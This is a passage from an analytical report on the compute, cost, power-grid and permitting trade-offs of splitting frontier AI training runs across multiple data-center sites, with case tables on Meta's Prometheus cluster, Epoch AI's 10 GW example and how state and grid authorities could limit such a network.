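Meta's newest models are the best counterexample. In October 2026, the company released Muse Wonder, which it trained on the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings that function "as a single machine". Goodput was above 85 percent in pretraining and above 90 percent in reinforcement learning. Training was interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be once every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs.

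Prometheus, which Meta calls a gigawatt-scale cluster, hasn't reached a gigawatt yet. In *Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 471 MW, up from 368 MW for most of 2026, and expects about 1,020 MW in 2028. Muse Wonder must therefore have trained on less than half the advertised capacity. The cluster combines ordinary data centers, rented buildings and weatherproof tents, spread along the full length of a business park.

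A lack of electricity has held Prometheus back. Satellite images from late August 2026 show twelve tents in the north of the park that look complete but have no power. Gas plants on the site should supply six of them by the end of November. Epoch AI expects the other six to wait until the middle of 2028 for another plant, although it calls that estimate conservative. If so, Meta could have six tents without power for almost two years. That would give a company a strong reason to put its chips at a second site, even if training there is slightly less efficient.

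The network that connects the buildings of Meta's Prometheus can also connect whole regions. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives its capacity as 16 to 48 Pbps for each pair of regions, about three to eight times what Epoch AI assumed between neighboring sites in its 10 GW example. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, a German article based on Meta's October post, reports that some of the connected buildings are more than 100 km apart. According to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, Meta plans to extend its AI systems across regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

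This makes Prometheus a less clear example of training in one town. Meta places the cluster in New Albany, and Epoch AI counts only buildings in the business park. It is unclear whether Muse Wonder's training used any of the more distant buildings. It seems that one town was enough to train a frontier model in 2026, but that Meta doesn't expect that to remain true.

Before Prometheus, Meta emptied five working data centers to make room for a single cluster of 129,000 GPUs, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026). This suggests that Meta could not combine just any set of distant data centers without drawbacks.

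### Larger campuses as well as more of them

Companies are planning other very large campuses too. Paul reports that Meta is building a 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana, which it expects to open in late 2027 or early 2028, and a 2 GW campus in Louisiana, its largest project. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, announced a $20 billion data center in Southaven, Mississippi, according to AP's *Big Tech Data Centers* (2026). These companies evidently think the cost and efficiency advantages of a very large campus justify the trouble of powering it.

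These companies have not rejected multi-site training. Microsoft is building one of the largest campuses and connecting it to one in Georgia.

The construction shows that companies are linking big sites rather than replacing them with small ones. Google's four sites in Iowa and Nebraska would average about 250 MW each if they reached a combined gigawatt, and they are the smallest sites in any known plan for a frontier-scale network. No developer is known to have pretrained a frontier model across dozens of small sites.

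| Case | Sites | Distance | Link capacity | Power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Several | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Developer's statement |
| Gemini 2.5 | Possibly one | Nearby buildings | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Developer's statement; distance inferred by outsiders |
| GPT-4.5 | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Developer's statement, reported second-hand |
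| Google in Iowa and Nebraska | 4 | 24 to 80 km | Not disclosed | About 1 GW forecast for 2026 | Inferred by outsiders; no named model |
| Fairwater | 2 | About 1,100 km | Not disclosed | 2,263 MW forecast for Wisconsin alone | Developer's statement about the link; no named model |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2 | About 1,000 km | Not disclosed | Roughly 6 MW | Measured in a published test |
| WhiteFiber | 2 | 84 km | 111.2 Tbps | Not disclosed | Vendor's claim about the network |
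| Muse Wonder on Prometheus | Probably 1 | One business park | 16 to 48 Pbps between regions | Up to 471 MW | Developer's statement; power estimated by outsiders |

### Which authorities the sites fall under

Even sites close together can fall under different authorities. Google's three sites around Omaha are close enough to visit in a morning, but Council Bluffs is in Iowa and the other two are across the Missouri River in Nebraska. The sites also fall under different regional grid operators, MISO on the Iowa side and SPP on the Nebraska side. If one city, state or grid operator refused Google, the company would still have at least one other site in the cluster.

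Nvidia's two sites, in Chicago and Ashburn, were about 40 times as far apart, in different US states and with different utilities. But both are in the territory of the grid operator PJM, which runs from Illinois to the Atlantic coast. If PJM delayed new connections throughout its territory, a larger version of the same network would face delays at both sites.

Central Ohio is more exposed to a single government decision. According to measuredai, the Google and Meta campuses there all lie in the territory of one utility, AEP Ohio, and within the PJM grid region. Ohio's utility commission has approved a tariff that makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. That decision changed the terms for every campus in the area. Meta's gas plants reduce its dependence on the grid, but they also need permits.

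Fairwater is the most widely dispersed of the identified networks. Its Wisconsin site is in the territory of MISO, a regional grid operator, while Georgia's utilities manage the grid themselves. No county, US state or grid operator has authority over both sites. The national government does, as it does over every other network whose locations are known, because all of them are entirely within the United States.

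## What splitting a run costs in computing, money and time

A well-equipped operator would probably lose about a tenth of its computing by splitting a pretraining run over many sites. Only part of that estimate rests on measurements, because nobody has published how much computing a frontier run lost by using several campuses. But even a loss of 30 percent would put a laboratory only a few months behind a rival with one unrestricted site, and the laboratory could easily lose more time than that waiting for a single very large grid connection.

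### Lost speed and extra work

The evidence is best for lost speed. Nvidia measured a loss of about 4 percent in its small test over 1,000 km. Epoch AI's 5 percent limit on the loss in its 10 GW example is only a calculation.

Ordinary faults on a single campus can waste more computing than that. In synchronous training, one chip that is 10 percent slower makes the whole run 10 percent slower. Patel and colleagues describe a run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which utilization fell from 40 to 30 percent as more chips slowed down. The company was losing a quarter of its computing until engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run.

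Synchronous training doesn't need extra data to reach the same quality, but DiLoCo might. On the most pessimistic extrapolation, training across 23 sites would take 1.8 times as much computing, so 44 percent of the computing would be wasted. Google's own tests, however, found almost no loss.

Nobody seems to have estimated the engineering work. Epoch mentions that splitting a run complicates scheduling, synchronization and checkpointing (saving copies of the model so that training can resume after a failure). Salaries are unlikely to matter much, since 500 engineers at $1 million a year would add about 0.2 percent to the price of 10 GW of data centers and chips. Time may matter more. According to Patel and colleagues, laboratories have practically stopped publishing their methods for handling failures, so a company that starts late has to work them out for itself.

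### The price of the network

Epoch AI estimates that the network for its 10 GW example would cost about $410 million. Burying fiber costs $53,000 per kilometer, and the 120 fiber pairs needed to carry 6 Pbps add about $6,700 per kilometer. That comes to roughly $290 million for a 4,800 km ring. Each of the 23 sites also needs about 240 switches at $21,600 each, which adds $120 million across all sites. Building the data centers would cost around $90 billion and filling them with server racks another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2 percent to the total.

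This leaves out what may be the most expensive component, the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each fiber pair carries 64 channels, and each channel needs a module at both ends, so 23 links would take about 350,000 modules. *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed 1B Revenue in 2026* (2025), by the market research firm Cignal AI, forecast that the whole industry would ship just over 200,000 suitable modules in 2026, fewer than this one network would need. Dividing the forecast revenue by the shipments gives roughly $5,000 per module, or $1.8 billion for Epoch's network.

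Epoch excludes amplifiers from its total because it thinks they would add only $2.4 to $4.8 million. That looks far too low. Patel and colleagues report that long routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km. If each of the 240 strands needs its own amplifier every 80 km, the ring needs about 14,400 of them, and Epoch's upper figure works out to about $330 each. The estimate makes more sense as a price per fiber pair, which would bring the total for amplifiers to $290 to $580 million.

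Epoch's estimate may also include too few switches. The switches it counts have just enough ports for the fiber and none to connect the servers, so the operator might need twice as many.

Epoch's price for burying the fiber is closer to actual costs. The Fiber Broadband Association (2026) puts the median cost of underground installation at $18 a foot, or about $59,000 a kilometer, up 3 percent from a year earlier. But its survey covers broadband networks, and a long-distance route may cost more. Zayo, a large American fiber company, is building a 649-mile route from Dallas to El Paso with a federal grant. Its *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2026) gives a budget of $91.9 million, or about $88,000 a kilometer. That includes some cell towers and a reserve for unexpected costs. It also includes $12.2 million for land, structures and rights of way, for which Epoch has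 no separate item.

An operator would probably want spare routes as well. Epoch's ring would still work after one cut, because the sites could pass their sums along the remaining chain, but a second cut would split the network in two. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber’s $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026) quotes an executive at BIG Fiber who says customers often want three or four separate routes.

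The table compares Epoch's prices with a deliberately high estimate, which assumes three separate routes at Zayo's cost per kilometer and amplifiers on all of them.

| Item | Epoch AI's estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber and installation | $290 million | $1.3 billion |
| Switches | $120 million | $240 million |
| Optical modules | Not included | $1.8 billion |
| Amplifiers | Not included | $1.7 billion |
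| Total | $410 million | $5 billion |

Even a $5 billion network would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a 10 GW project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center, including its chips, typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so 10 GW would cost about $300 billion.

Higher bandwidth would raise the price mainly because the equipment at the ends of each link has to grow with the traffic. Patel and colleagues point out that most of the money for laying fiber goes on permits and digging, so laying 1,000 pairs costs only slightly more than laying 200. If the run could only use smaller batches and needed 22 Pbps per link, the extra fiber would add less than $100 million per route, while the modules would cost about $6.5 billion.

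### How long the fiber takes

Time may be a bigger problem than money. Zayo's grant for the Dallas route began in July 2023, and the company planned to finish in December 2026. By the end of March 2026 it had completed 28 percent of the project, measured mainly by spending, when it should have reached 65 percent. One railroad contract had stalled for months, and Zayo was still waiting for permission to cross a levee. The company says these problems haven't significantly changed the schedule, but it would have to do over 70 percent of the work in nine months to finish on time. It's also unclear how much fiber is in the ground, since Zayo's report gives more than 700,000 feet (about 133 miles) in one place and 62 miles in another.

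A privately funded route might take less time, but Epoch's ring is more than four times as long and would cross many US states. Epoch acknowledges that the permits would be complex to arrange but does not estimate how long they would take.

Leasing could avoid much of this delay. Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI* reports that Zayo is building 8,000 miles of long-distance routes for an unnamed AI infrastructure company and other customers, at a cost "in the billions". The new routes include Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia, and Columbus to Indianapolis, which cross the region in Epoch's example. Zayo is burying enough conduit for about 20,000 fiber strands, while Epoch's network needs 240 on each link.

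Other companies want the same fiber. ISE Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Record Demand for Fiber Networks and Bandwidth Capacity* reports that demand for long-distance "dark" fiber, which customers lease and connect to their own equipment, doubled between 2024 and 2025 among Zayo's largest customers. POTs and PANs' *Is There a Fiber Crunch?* (2026) cites predictions that buyers may wait up to a year for some types of cable and that data centers will need 92,000 miles of new routes over five years. Epoch's ring would be about 3 percent of that mileage.

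The fiber need not delay a run if work on it starts at the same time as work on the data centers. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. A fiber route as slow to build as Dallas to El Paso would take about as long as the slowest of these sites.

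### Whether smaller sites cost more

There is little good evidence on how the cost per megawatt changes with a data center's size. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* gives a yearly cost of $8.5 million per MW for a typical 1 GW data center, including chips, buildings and electricity. An earlier model of a 100 MW facility gave $10.8 million, or 27 percent more. But Epoch also changed the type of server and updated other prices between the two estimates, so size may explain very little of the difference. The sites in the 10 GW example would average 435 MW, so any extra cost per megawatt should be smaller for them than for a 100 MW facility.

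Computing hardware makes up most of the cost, and a rack costs about the same anywhere. In Epoch's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, hardware accounts for $30 billion and everything else for $14 billion. If using smaller sites raised those other costs by 10 percent, the total would rise by about 3 percent. The 10 percent is a guess, but at that rate lost economies of scale could cost more than the whole fiber network.

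A site's location may affect construction cost more than its size does. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* puts the cost at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW across the United States and Canada, not counting chips. An operator that can use medium-sized sites has more places to choose from, and some may be cheaper than the few that can power a huge campus.

Large sites don't seem to take longer to build. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined 138 projects due to open in 2025 and found that large campuses often finished as fast as smaller facilities, or faster. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction, credits standardized designs and better control of suppliers. The comparison is weak because 94 percent of the projects were large-scale campuses. The average project also had only 65 MW, so the findings are of little use for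 comparing a 400 MW site with a 4 GW one.

### Adding up the parts

| Part of the cost | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost speed | 4 to 5% of computing | Measured with two sites at about 6 MW; calculated for 23 sites at 10 GW |
| Extra computing for equal quality | None if synchronous; up to 44% lost with DiLoCo | Worst case extrapolated from small models |
| Network | 0.2 to 2% of total cost | Calculated from component prices |
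| Smaller sites | About 3% of total cost | Guess |
| Engineering | Unknown | No published estimate |

Suppose an operator with good fiber loses 5 percent of its speed and pays 5 percent more for the same hardware. On a fixed budget, it gets about 90 percent of the useful computing it would have gotten from one campus. An operator limited by electricity rather than money would lose only the 5 percent of speed.

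### The lead this gives a rival

A loss of computing is easier to judge as a loss of time. Suppose a rival has one unrestricted site, and a laboratory with the same resources gets only a fraction (1 − x) of the rival's computing because it has to split its runs. If the laboratory's computing grows by a factor of g each year, it will reach the rival's present level after t years, where:

(1 − x) × gᵗ = 1

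t = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln(g)

The computing used for frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. A growth factor of 2.5 would be a marked slowdown.

| Computing lost | Rival's lead if g = 5 | Rival's lead if g = 2.5 | Extra time for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 days | 20 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 42 days | 11 days |
| 30% | 81 days | 142 days | 43 days |
| 44% | 132 days | 231 days | 79 days |

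The last column shows that a laboratory can catch up more simply by training for longer. One that loses 10 percent of its computing can train the same model in 111 days instead of 100, so the rival's lead on any one model may be shorter than the formula implies.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the laboratory keeps growing, which refusals of sites could prevent. Suppose the rival's computing grows fivefold each year, but refusals hold the laboratory to 2.5-fold growth. If the laboratory also loses 10 percent of its computing to splitting, it will have 45 percent as much as the rival after one year and about 23 percent after two. Nearly all of the gap comes from slower growth. A government that limits a laboratory's total power therefore gains much more time for its preferred project than the few weeks it would gain by only forcing the laboratory to spread out.

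### When splitting is worth it

A laboratory that can't get a large campus immediately has to choose between waiting and splitting. Waiting t years leaves it as far behind as losing a share x of its computing, where:

x = 1 − g⁻ᵗ

This gives the largest loss at which splitting still pays.

| Time saved by splitting | Break-even loss if g = 5 | Break-even loss if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 20% |
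| 6 months | 55% | 37% |
| 12 months | 80% | 60% |

If splitting a run loses about 10 percent of the computing, it is worthwhile when it brings the computing into use more than three and a half weeks earlier, or more than six weeks earlier if growth is slower. If it saves a full year, it is worthwhile even when the sites waste more than half their computing. When the alternative is to wait several years for one huge grid connection, the lost efficiency hardly matters.

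The time saved is much less certain than the loss. Epoch's figure of more than 55 months applies to any connection above 200 MW, and all 23 sites in its example are larger than that. A 10 GW run would need more than 50 sites to keep each one below 200 MW. If the fiber isn't ready, the operator also has to wait for it or use DiLoCo over slower links in the meantime.

Data center projects are also often late. SynMax reports that developers announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, with over 30 GW of capacity, but that only about 200 projects and 10 GW were likely to open on time. An operator with 23 sites should expect some to be late, but it could start training without them, since the average site would hold only about 4 percent of its capacity. An operator with a single 10 GW campus might have nothing to train on if the campus were late, unless the developer opened it in stages.

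### Why companies still prefer one campus

For now, companies can fit their largest runs on one campus, so splitting them would add work without producing a bigger model. Every long link adds another possible failure during a run. At each new location, companies have to deal with different regulators and find more skilled workers and materials. A single campus also allows a wider choice of training methods, because it can run any method designed for dispersed sites as well as some that dispersed sites can't.

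Even companies with linked campuses may keep pretraining in one place. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that pretraining in Microsoft's network typically stays at a single site. This is weak evidence, because the article quotes nobody at Microsoft on the point and its publisher says it was partly produced with AI.

In October 2025, Epoch AI predicted that companies would get as much power as they could at each site and split their runs only when they had to. It expected single sites of up to about a gigawatt. For more than 10 gigawatts, it expected networks of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

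Colossus 2 already exceeds the first figure, and Epoch and EPRI forecast that the largest runs could pass 10 GW around the end of the decade. A laboratory that couldn't get permission for a large campus would have reason to split its runs much sooner.

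## Where many smaller power connections could be found

Splitting a training run over many sites helps a laboratory only if it can get enough mid-sized grid connections. The US grid could meet tens of gigawatts of new demand for most of the year, but not in the few hours when other customers need the most power. A site that agrees to use less power in those hours may be able to connect years earlier. Smaller sites also avoid some of the construction that a giant campus needs, but they face the same queue and equipment shortage.

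### Why the grid has unused capacity

Utilities build enough power plants and lines for the highest demand they expect, which may come on one very hot afternoon or one freezing morning. For the rest of the year, much of that equipment is barely used. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), examined 22 areas that account for 95 percent of US peak demand. Average demand in these areas was only 53 percent of the peak. The other 47 percent isn't all available, because plants need maintenance and sometimes break down, but there is clearly a lot of spare capacity outside the peak hours.

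A site of a few hundred megawatts normally needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers cut the power in a fault. The lines leading to it have to carry the extra load without overheating, even when another line fails. If they can't, the utility has to replace the wires or build a new line. Replacing wires can take as little as two or three years, while a new transmission line often takes seven to ten, according to *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025).

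Equipment is scarce too. Norris and colleagues report that by 2024 buyers were waiting two to five years for transformers, up from less than a year in 2020. The wait for high-voltage circuit breakers was almost three years.

The utility also needs enough power plants to supply the site when demand peaks. A customer with "firm" service can draw full power at any time, so the utility has to plan for the customer to do so in the worst hour of the year. Conditions in that hour often determine whether the grid needs an expensive upgrade.

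### How Epoch AI chose its 23 plants

For its 10 GW example, Epoch AI looked for gas plants in the eastern United States that produce much less electricity than they could. It started with government records of gas plants larger than 300 MW, then used their output in 2024 to estimate the spare capacity of each:

capacity factor = electricity generated in a year / (maximum output × hours in a year)

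spare capacity = maximum output × (1 − capacity factor)

The 23 plants listed have 10,031 MW of unused capacity in total. Rock Springs in Maryland has the most. It generates about 2 percent of what it could, which leaves 779 MW unused. NRG Rockford II in Illinois has the least, at 307 MW.

Epoch's coordinates put two plants in Monroe, Georgia, within about a kilometer of each other, and the same is true of two plants in Sayreville, New Jersey. Each pair probably relies on some of the same lines, so the list covers about 21 separate locations.

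An annual average also doesn't show when the power is available. Suppose an 800 MW plant runs at full output for half the year and stands idle for the other half. Epoch's formula gives it 400 MW of spare capacity, but for half the year it has none. Epoch uses the plants only as a rough guide to the power available nearby, and thinks it unlikely that these particular plants could spare so much.

### Why idle plants may not be spare

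The Rock Springs plant is idle most of the time because the grid needs it mainly at peak hours. A data center beside it that drew a constant 779 MW would take nearly all of its output during those hours, so the grid would need another plant to replace that power.

This is a serious problem in PJM's territory, which includes most of the plants on Epoch's list. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* reports that the last two auctions failed to secure enough capacity. The July 2026 auction fell short by 6,831 MW, about two-thirds of what Epoch's training run would use.

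### How much room there is if data centers cut back

The objection is much weaker if the data center doesn't need power at the peak. Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the grid could accept on that condition. They used hourly records from 2016 to 2024 and took the highest summer and winter demand in each area as the limits the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off in each hour:

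cut = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit

If the result is negative, no cut is necessary. Suppose a grid has a limit of 100 GW and 10 GW of new data centers. When existing demand is 85 GW, the data centers can run normally. At 94 GW they have to cut their use by 4 GW, or 40 percent, and at 100 GW they have to stop drawing power.

The researchers increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would otherwise use in a year.

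| Share of yearly electricity cut | Room for new load | Hours per year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Epoch describes the first row as slowing the GPUs for 22 hours a year, which is what 0.25 percent would equal if every cut were a complete shutdown. In the Duke study, the cuts are spread over 85 hours and average about a quarter of the load. In almost nine out of ten of those hours, the data centers could keep at least half their power.

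The estimate leaves out the limits of transmission lines, so it doesn't show whether a particular substation could supply a particular site. It may also be too low, because grid operators plan for more demand than the highest they have recorded. But PJM, at least, has little of that margin left.

### A later test of the Duke estimate

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) tested the idea with a model of the US power system in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. Johnson and Blanford work at EPRI. The model divides the country into 16 regions, uses the power plants and batteries that existed in 2024, and puts new load wherever it requires the smallest cuts.

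| New load | Yearly electricity cut | Average hours with some cut | Regions with a cut deeper than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | Less than 0.1% | 2 | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | Less than 0.1% | 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 15 of 16 |

The total cuts are similar to those in the Duke study, but Johnson and colleagues emphasize how deep the worst ones are. With 50 GW of new load, no cut lasts more than eight hours, but data centers in most regions have to switch off almost completely at least once a year. The Duke method also implies this, since the new load gets no power when existing demand reaches the limit. A site that can only reduce its power use by a quarter wouldn't qualify unless it had generators or batteries to cover the rest.

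Location also matters. The model can add 10 GW, the same amount as Epoch's training run, without any cuts, but 90 percent of that is in California, Texas and a southern mountain region, where many batteries can shift their output to the peak hour. None of Epoch's plants are in these places, and other customers will want the same power. EPRI expects data centers to add 49 GW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

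Many developers are choosing places where the grid has much less room. They have announced about 13 GW of data centers in the region that includes Virginia, compared with less than 4 GW in the model's allocation. With no new power plants, data centers there would have to cut back their power use for more than 550 hours a year. An operator that can split a training run across sites has an advantage because it can put each site where the grid has room.

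Johnson and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds, mainly because the model omits transmission limits within each region. However, they also assume that no region had surplus capacity in 2024, so any region that did have some could accept more load than the model allows.

### What happens to a run when one site cuts back

Few data centers could cut their power use by 90 percent without stopping most of their work. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large data center could cut its power use by about a quarter for several hours by slowing its chips and managing its workload. Field experiments have achieved reductions of 10 to 40 percent.

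Operators with several sites can also move work between them. In one test, engineers moved part of a live AI service from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak, and users' waiting times barely changed. Khanal and colleagues then modeled PJM with a realistic mix of data center workloads, half of which could be postponed or moved. In the model, this flexibility lowered the cost of the power system by 6 percent in 2028 and 19 percent in 2038, mainly because data centers could shift work between areas.

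A large training run has less room to shift work between sites, because they are all already running at full speed. If one site slows down, the others can take over part of its work, but every batch then takes longer.

If an average site in Epoch's network slows down by a quarter but keeps its usual share of each batch, it needs a third more time, and the other sites have to wait for it. If the operator reduces the site's share to match its speed, the whole run slows by only about 1 percent. Even if the site shuts down, the remaining 22 can finish each batch in about 5.0 seconds instead of 4.8. The software must be able to keep running when a site drops out, as Meta's system and Decoupled DiLoCo both can.

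If each of the 23 sites had to cut back for 85 hours a year, a training run that stopped whenever any site cut back would lose about 1 percent of the year if all the cuts coincided, and 22 percent if none overlapped. Redistributing the work instead would reduce the loss to about 0.25 percent in either case.

A heat wave could affect many eastern sites at once. If sites with half the computing power had to shut down together, each batch would take twice as long until they returned. That would be tolerable for a few hours, but Johnson and colleagues found that with 125 GW or more of new load, some regions would need cuts lasting several days.

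When power cuts are brief and occasional, the lost computing costs little. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million a year per megawatt for a large data center, 0.25 percent of its time is worth about $21,000 per megawatt. An operator should be willing to pay that to connect even a few weeks earlier. On-site generators would avoid the lost computing, but Johnson and colleagues point out that they would be expensive for the few hours they ran and would rely on the same strained supply chains as new power plants.

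### Whether data centers have accepted such terms

Technology companies support cutting their power use more readily when it is voluntary and gets them connected sooner. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which wants faster connections for data centers that make verifiable promises to reduce their demand. It claims this could make room for about 100 GW. Johnson and colleagues put the practical total at about half that, even with ideal locations. An EPRI presentation (2026) lists Google, Meta and Nvidia as participants in EPRI's program on flexible data centers. Joining such groups shows interest but doesn't commit a company to switching anything off.

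According to Latitude Media's *A status update on data center flexibility*, Amazon, Microsoft and the power producer Constellation objected to an earlier PJM proposal that would have made cuts in power use mandatory. A key problem, in Norris's view, was that the proposal offered no defined path to a faster connection in return. By contrast, a proposal in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid region in the central United States, could connect flexible customers in as little as 90 days.

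In October 2026, the national regulator, FERC, rejected most of PJM's next plan, which would have cut off large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that the commission thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains that PJM therefore can't single out data centers to lose power first in an emergency, and that state officials have to decide the order.

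In November, PJM proposed new types of service, including a "non-firm" one for customers willing to accept interruptions. All six grid operators that FERC had ordered to justify or change their rules have now filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the proposals differ on costs, on curtailment and on whether customers must bring their own power supply. A company with sites in several regions would have to follow several sets of rules.

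Texas has gone further with a 2025 law that requires large customers to install equipment that can disconnect them remotely and to use less power during grid emergencies. The state began implementing it in 2026, so data centers there have to accept these terms.

### How long connections take

Epoch AI's figure of more than 55 months for requests above 200 MW may describe power plants waiting to connect rather than data centers. Newer figures also show long waits, but they don't distinguish between medium and very large sites. Brancucci and colleagues give three to seven years for US data centers, and Norris and colleagues report that some utilities have quoted seven to ten years.

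PJM's proposed new process would put medium-sized sites through the same study as huge ones. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that the process would cover every customer needing at least 50 MW at one location. The study would take 12 months, which PJM says should be twice as fast as the current process. But PJM doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027. A 10 GW training run would need more than 200 sites to keep each one below the 50 MW threshold.

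### Ten requests for 500 MW or one for 5 GW

The best evidence on 500 MW sites comes from Brancucci and colleagues, who examined six possible locations in one PJM utility's territory. Transmission limits affected four of them, and a shortage of power plants affected all six. The researchers concluded that flexible sites could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual. Each site would contract for its own generating capacity and accept limits on its grid power when lines or power plants were under strain. It would use batteries or generators, or reduce its computing, for 40 to 70 hours a year.

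Google funded the study. The time savings depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions that an ordinary connection takes two years and major transmission upgrades take five to seven. Their modeling shows that the sites could operate within the grid's limits, but it doesn't show that a utility would connect them in two years.

If those six sites were typical, about three out of ten 500 MW sites could connect without a major transmission upgrade. An operator with ten sites that insisted on firm service might get 1.5 GW fairly soon, if it found the generating capacity, and wait years for the rest. To find ten sites that didn't need a major upgrade, it would have to investigate about thirty. Filing requests for all thirty would be expensive because the new rules impose upfront deposits and readiness requirements.

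The search would be easier if planners identified suitable places in advance. Khanal and colleagues describe an earlier model of an artificial Texas grid in which this cut the wait to connect a 2 GW data center from years to months.

Ten 500 MW sites need as much generating capacity as one 5 GW campus, and roughly as many transformers. If they are all in PJM, they also face the same regional shortage of power plants. Their main advantage is that each site needs less transmission capacity. A 5 GW campus would use most of the capacity of the largest US power corridors, while a 500 MW site would use less than a tenth.

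Utilities may also prefer smaller customers. Epoch AI notes that utilities worry about building for an AI company that later goes bankrupt or needs less power than it expected. A utility could replace a 500 MW customer more easily than a 5 GW one.

An operator is therefore likely to get some power sooner from ten small requests than from one large one, especially if it spreads them across grid regions and accepts power cuts at peak hours. The slowest of the ten could still take as long as the large request.

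## What a refused permit removes from a dispersed network

The damage a refusal does to a dispersed network depends on how many of its sites one authority controls. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the most a town or county could remove is about 9 percent of the power, and the most a US state could remove is 24 percent. About 71 percent seems to lie in the territory of one grid operator, PJM. Most refusals in 2026 have come from local authorities, and dispersal protects a network well against those, but less well against statewide pauses like the ones in Texas and New York, which can stop every new site in the state at once.

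### Who controls the power in Epoch's example

Epoch AI gives the coordinates and spare capacity of the 23 gas plants in its example, so the power can be totaled by US state. The last column below shows how long a 100-day run would take without each state's sites, assuming that computing is proportional to power and that the operator finds no replacement sites.

| US state | Sites | Power | Share of network | Length of run without them |
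|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 6 | 2,364 MW | 24% | 131 days |
| Pennsylvania | 5 | 2,036 MW | 20% | 125 days |
| Georgia | 4 | 1,709 MW | 17% | 121 days |
| Maryland | 2 | 1,096 MW | 11% | 112 days |
| New Jersey | 2 | 895 MW | 9% | 110 days |
| Ohio | 1 | 702 MW | 7% | 108 days |
| Virginia | 1 | 493 MW | 5% | 105 days |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 384 MW | 4% | 104 days |
| South Carolina | 1 | 352 MW | 4% | 104 days |

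No single US state could stop the run. If frontier computing grows fivefold a year, losing Illinois would put the laboratory about two months behind a rival that kept all its sites. Losing both Illinois and Pennsylvania would lengthen the run to 178 days.

A county has much less leverage. Losing one average site adds four to five days. The worst local case is probably Sayreville, New Jersey, where two neighboring plants account for all of the state's 895 MW. A local authority that refused both would add ten days.

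The grid is far more concentrated. Epoch doesn't name each plant's grid operator, so this table goes by location.

| Grid area | Sites | Share of network | Length of run without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 16 | 71% | 347 days |
| Georgia's utilities | 4 | 17% | 121 days |
| MISO | 2 | 8% | 109 days |
| South Carolina's utilities | 1 | 4% | 104 days |

The Holland plant in south-central Illinois is probably in MISO's territory. If it is in PJM's instead, PJM's share rises to 76 percent, and a run without PJM would take 410 days. That is close to the 14 or 15 months that EPRI cites as the longest worthwhile run.

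PJM is more likely to delay the sites than to refuse them, but a delay would affect all 16 at once, and the operator would have to start with 29 percent of its power or wait. The operator could avoid much of this risk by choosing different locations. Epoch didn't try to limit the share of capacity under any one authority. Moving half of the PJM capacity to other grid regions would cut PJM's share to about 36 percent.

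All 23 sites would still be under one national government.

### A simple model of refusals

Suppose a laboratory asks for power at N sites of equal size, and each site has the same probability, p, of being refused, independently of the others. On average, the laboratory gets a share of 1 − p of the power it asks for, regardless of N. If p is 0.3, that average is 70 percent, whether the laboratory asks for one site or 23.

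Dispersal changes how far the result is likely to be from that average. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance, is:

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

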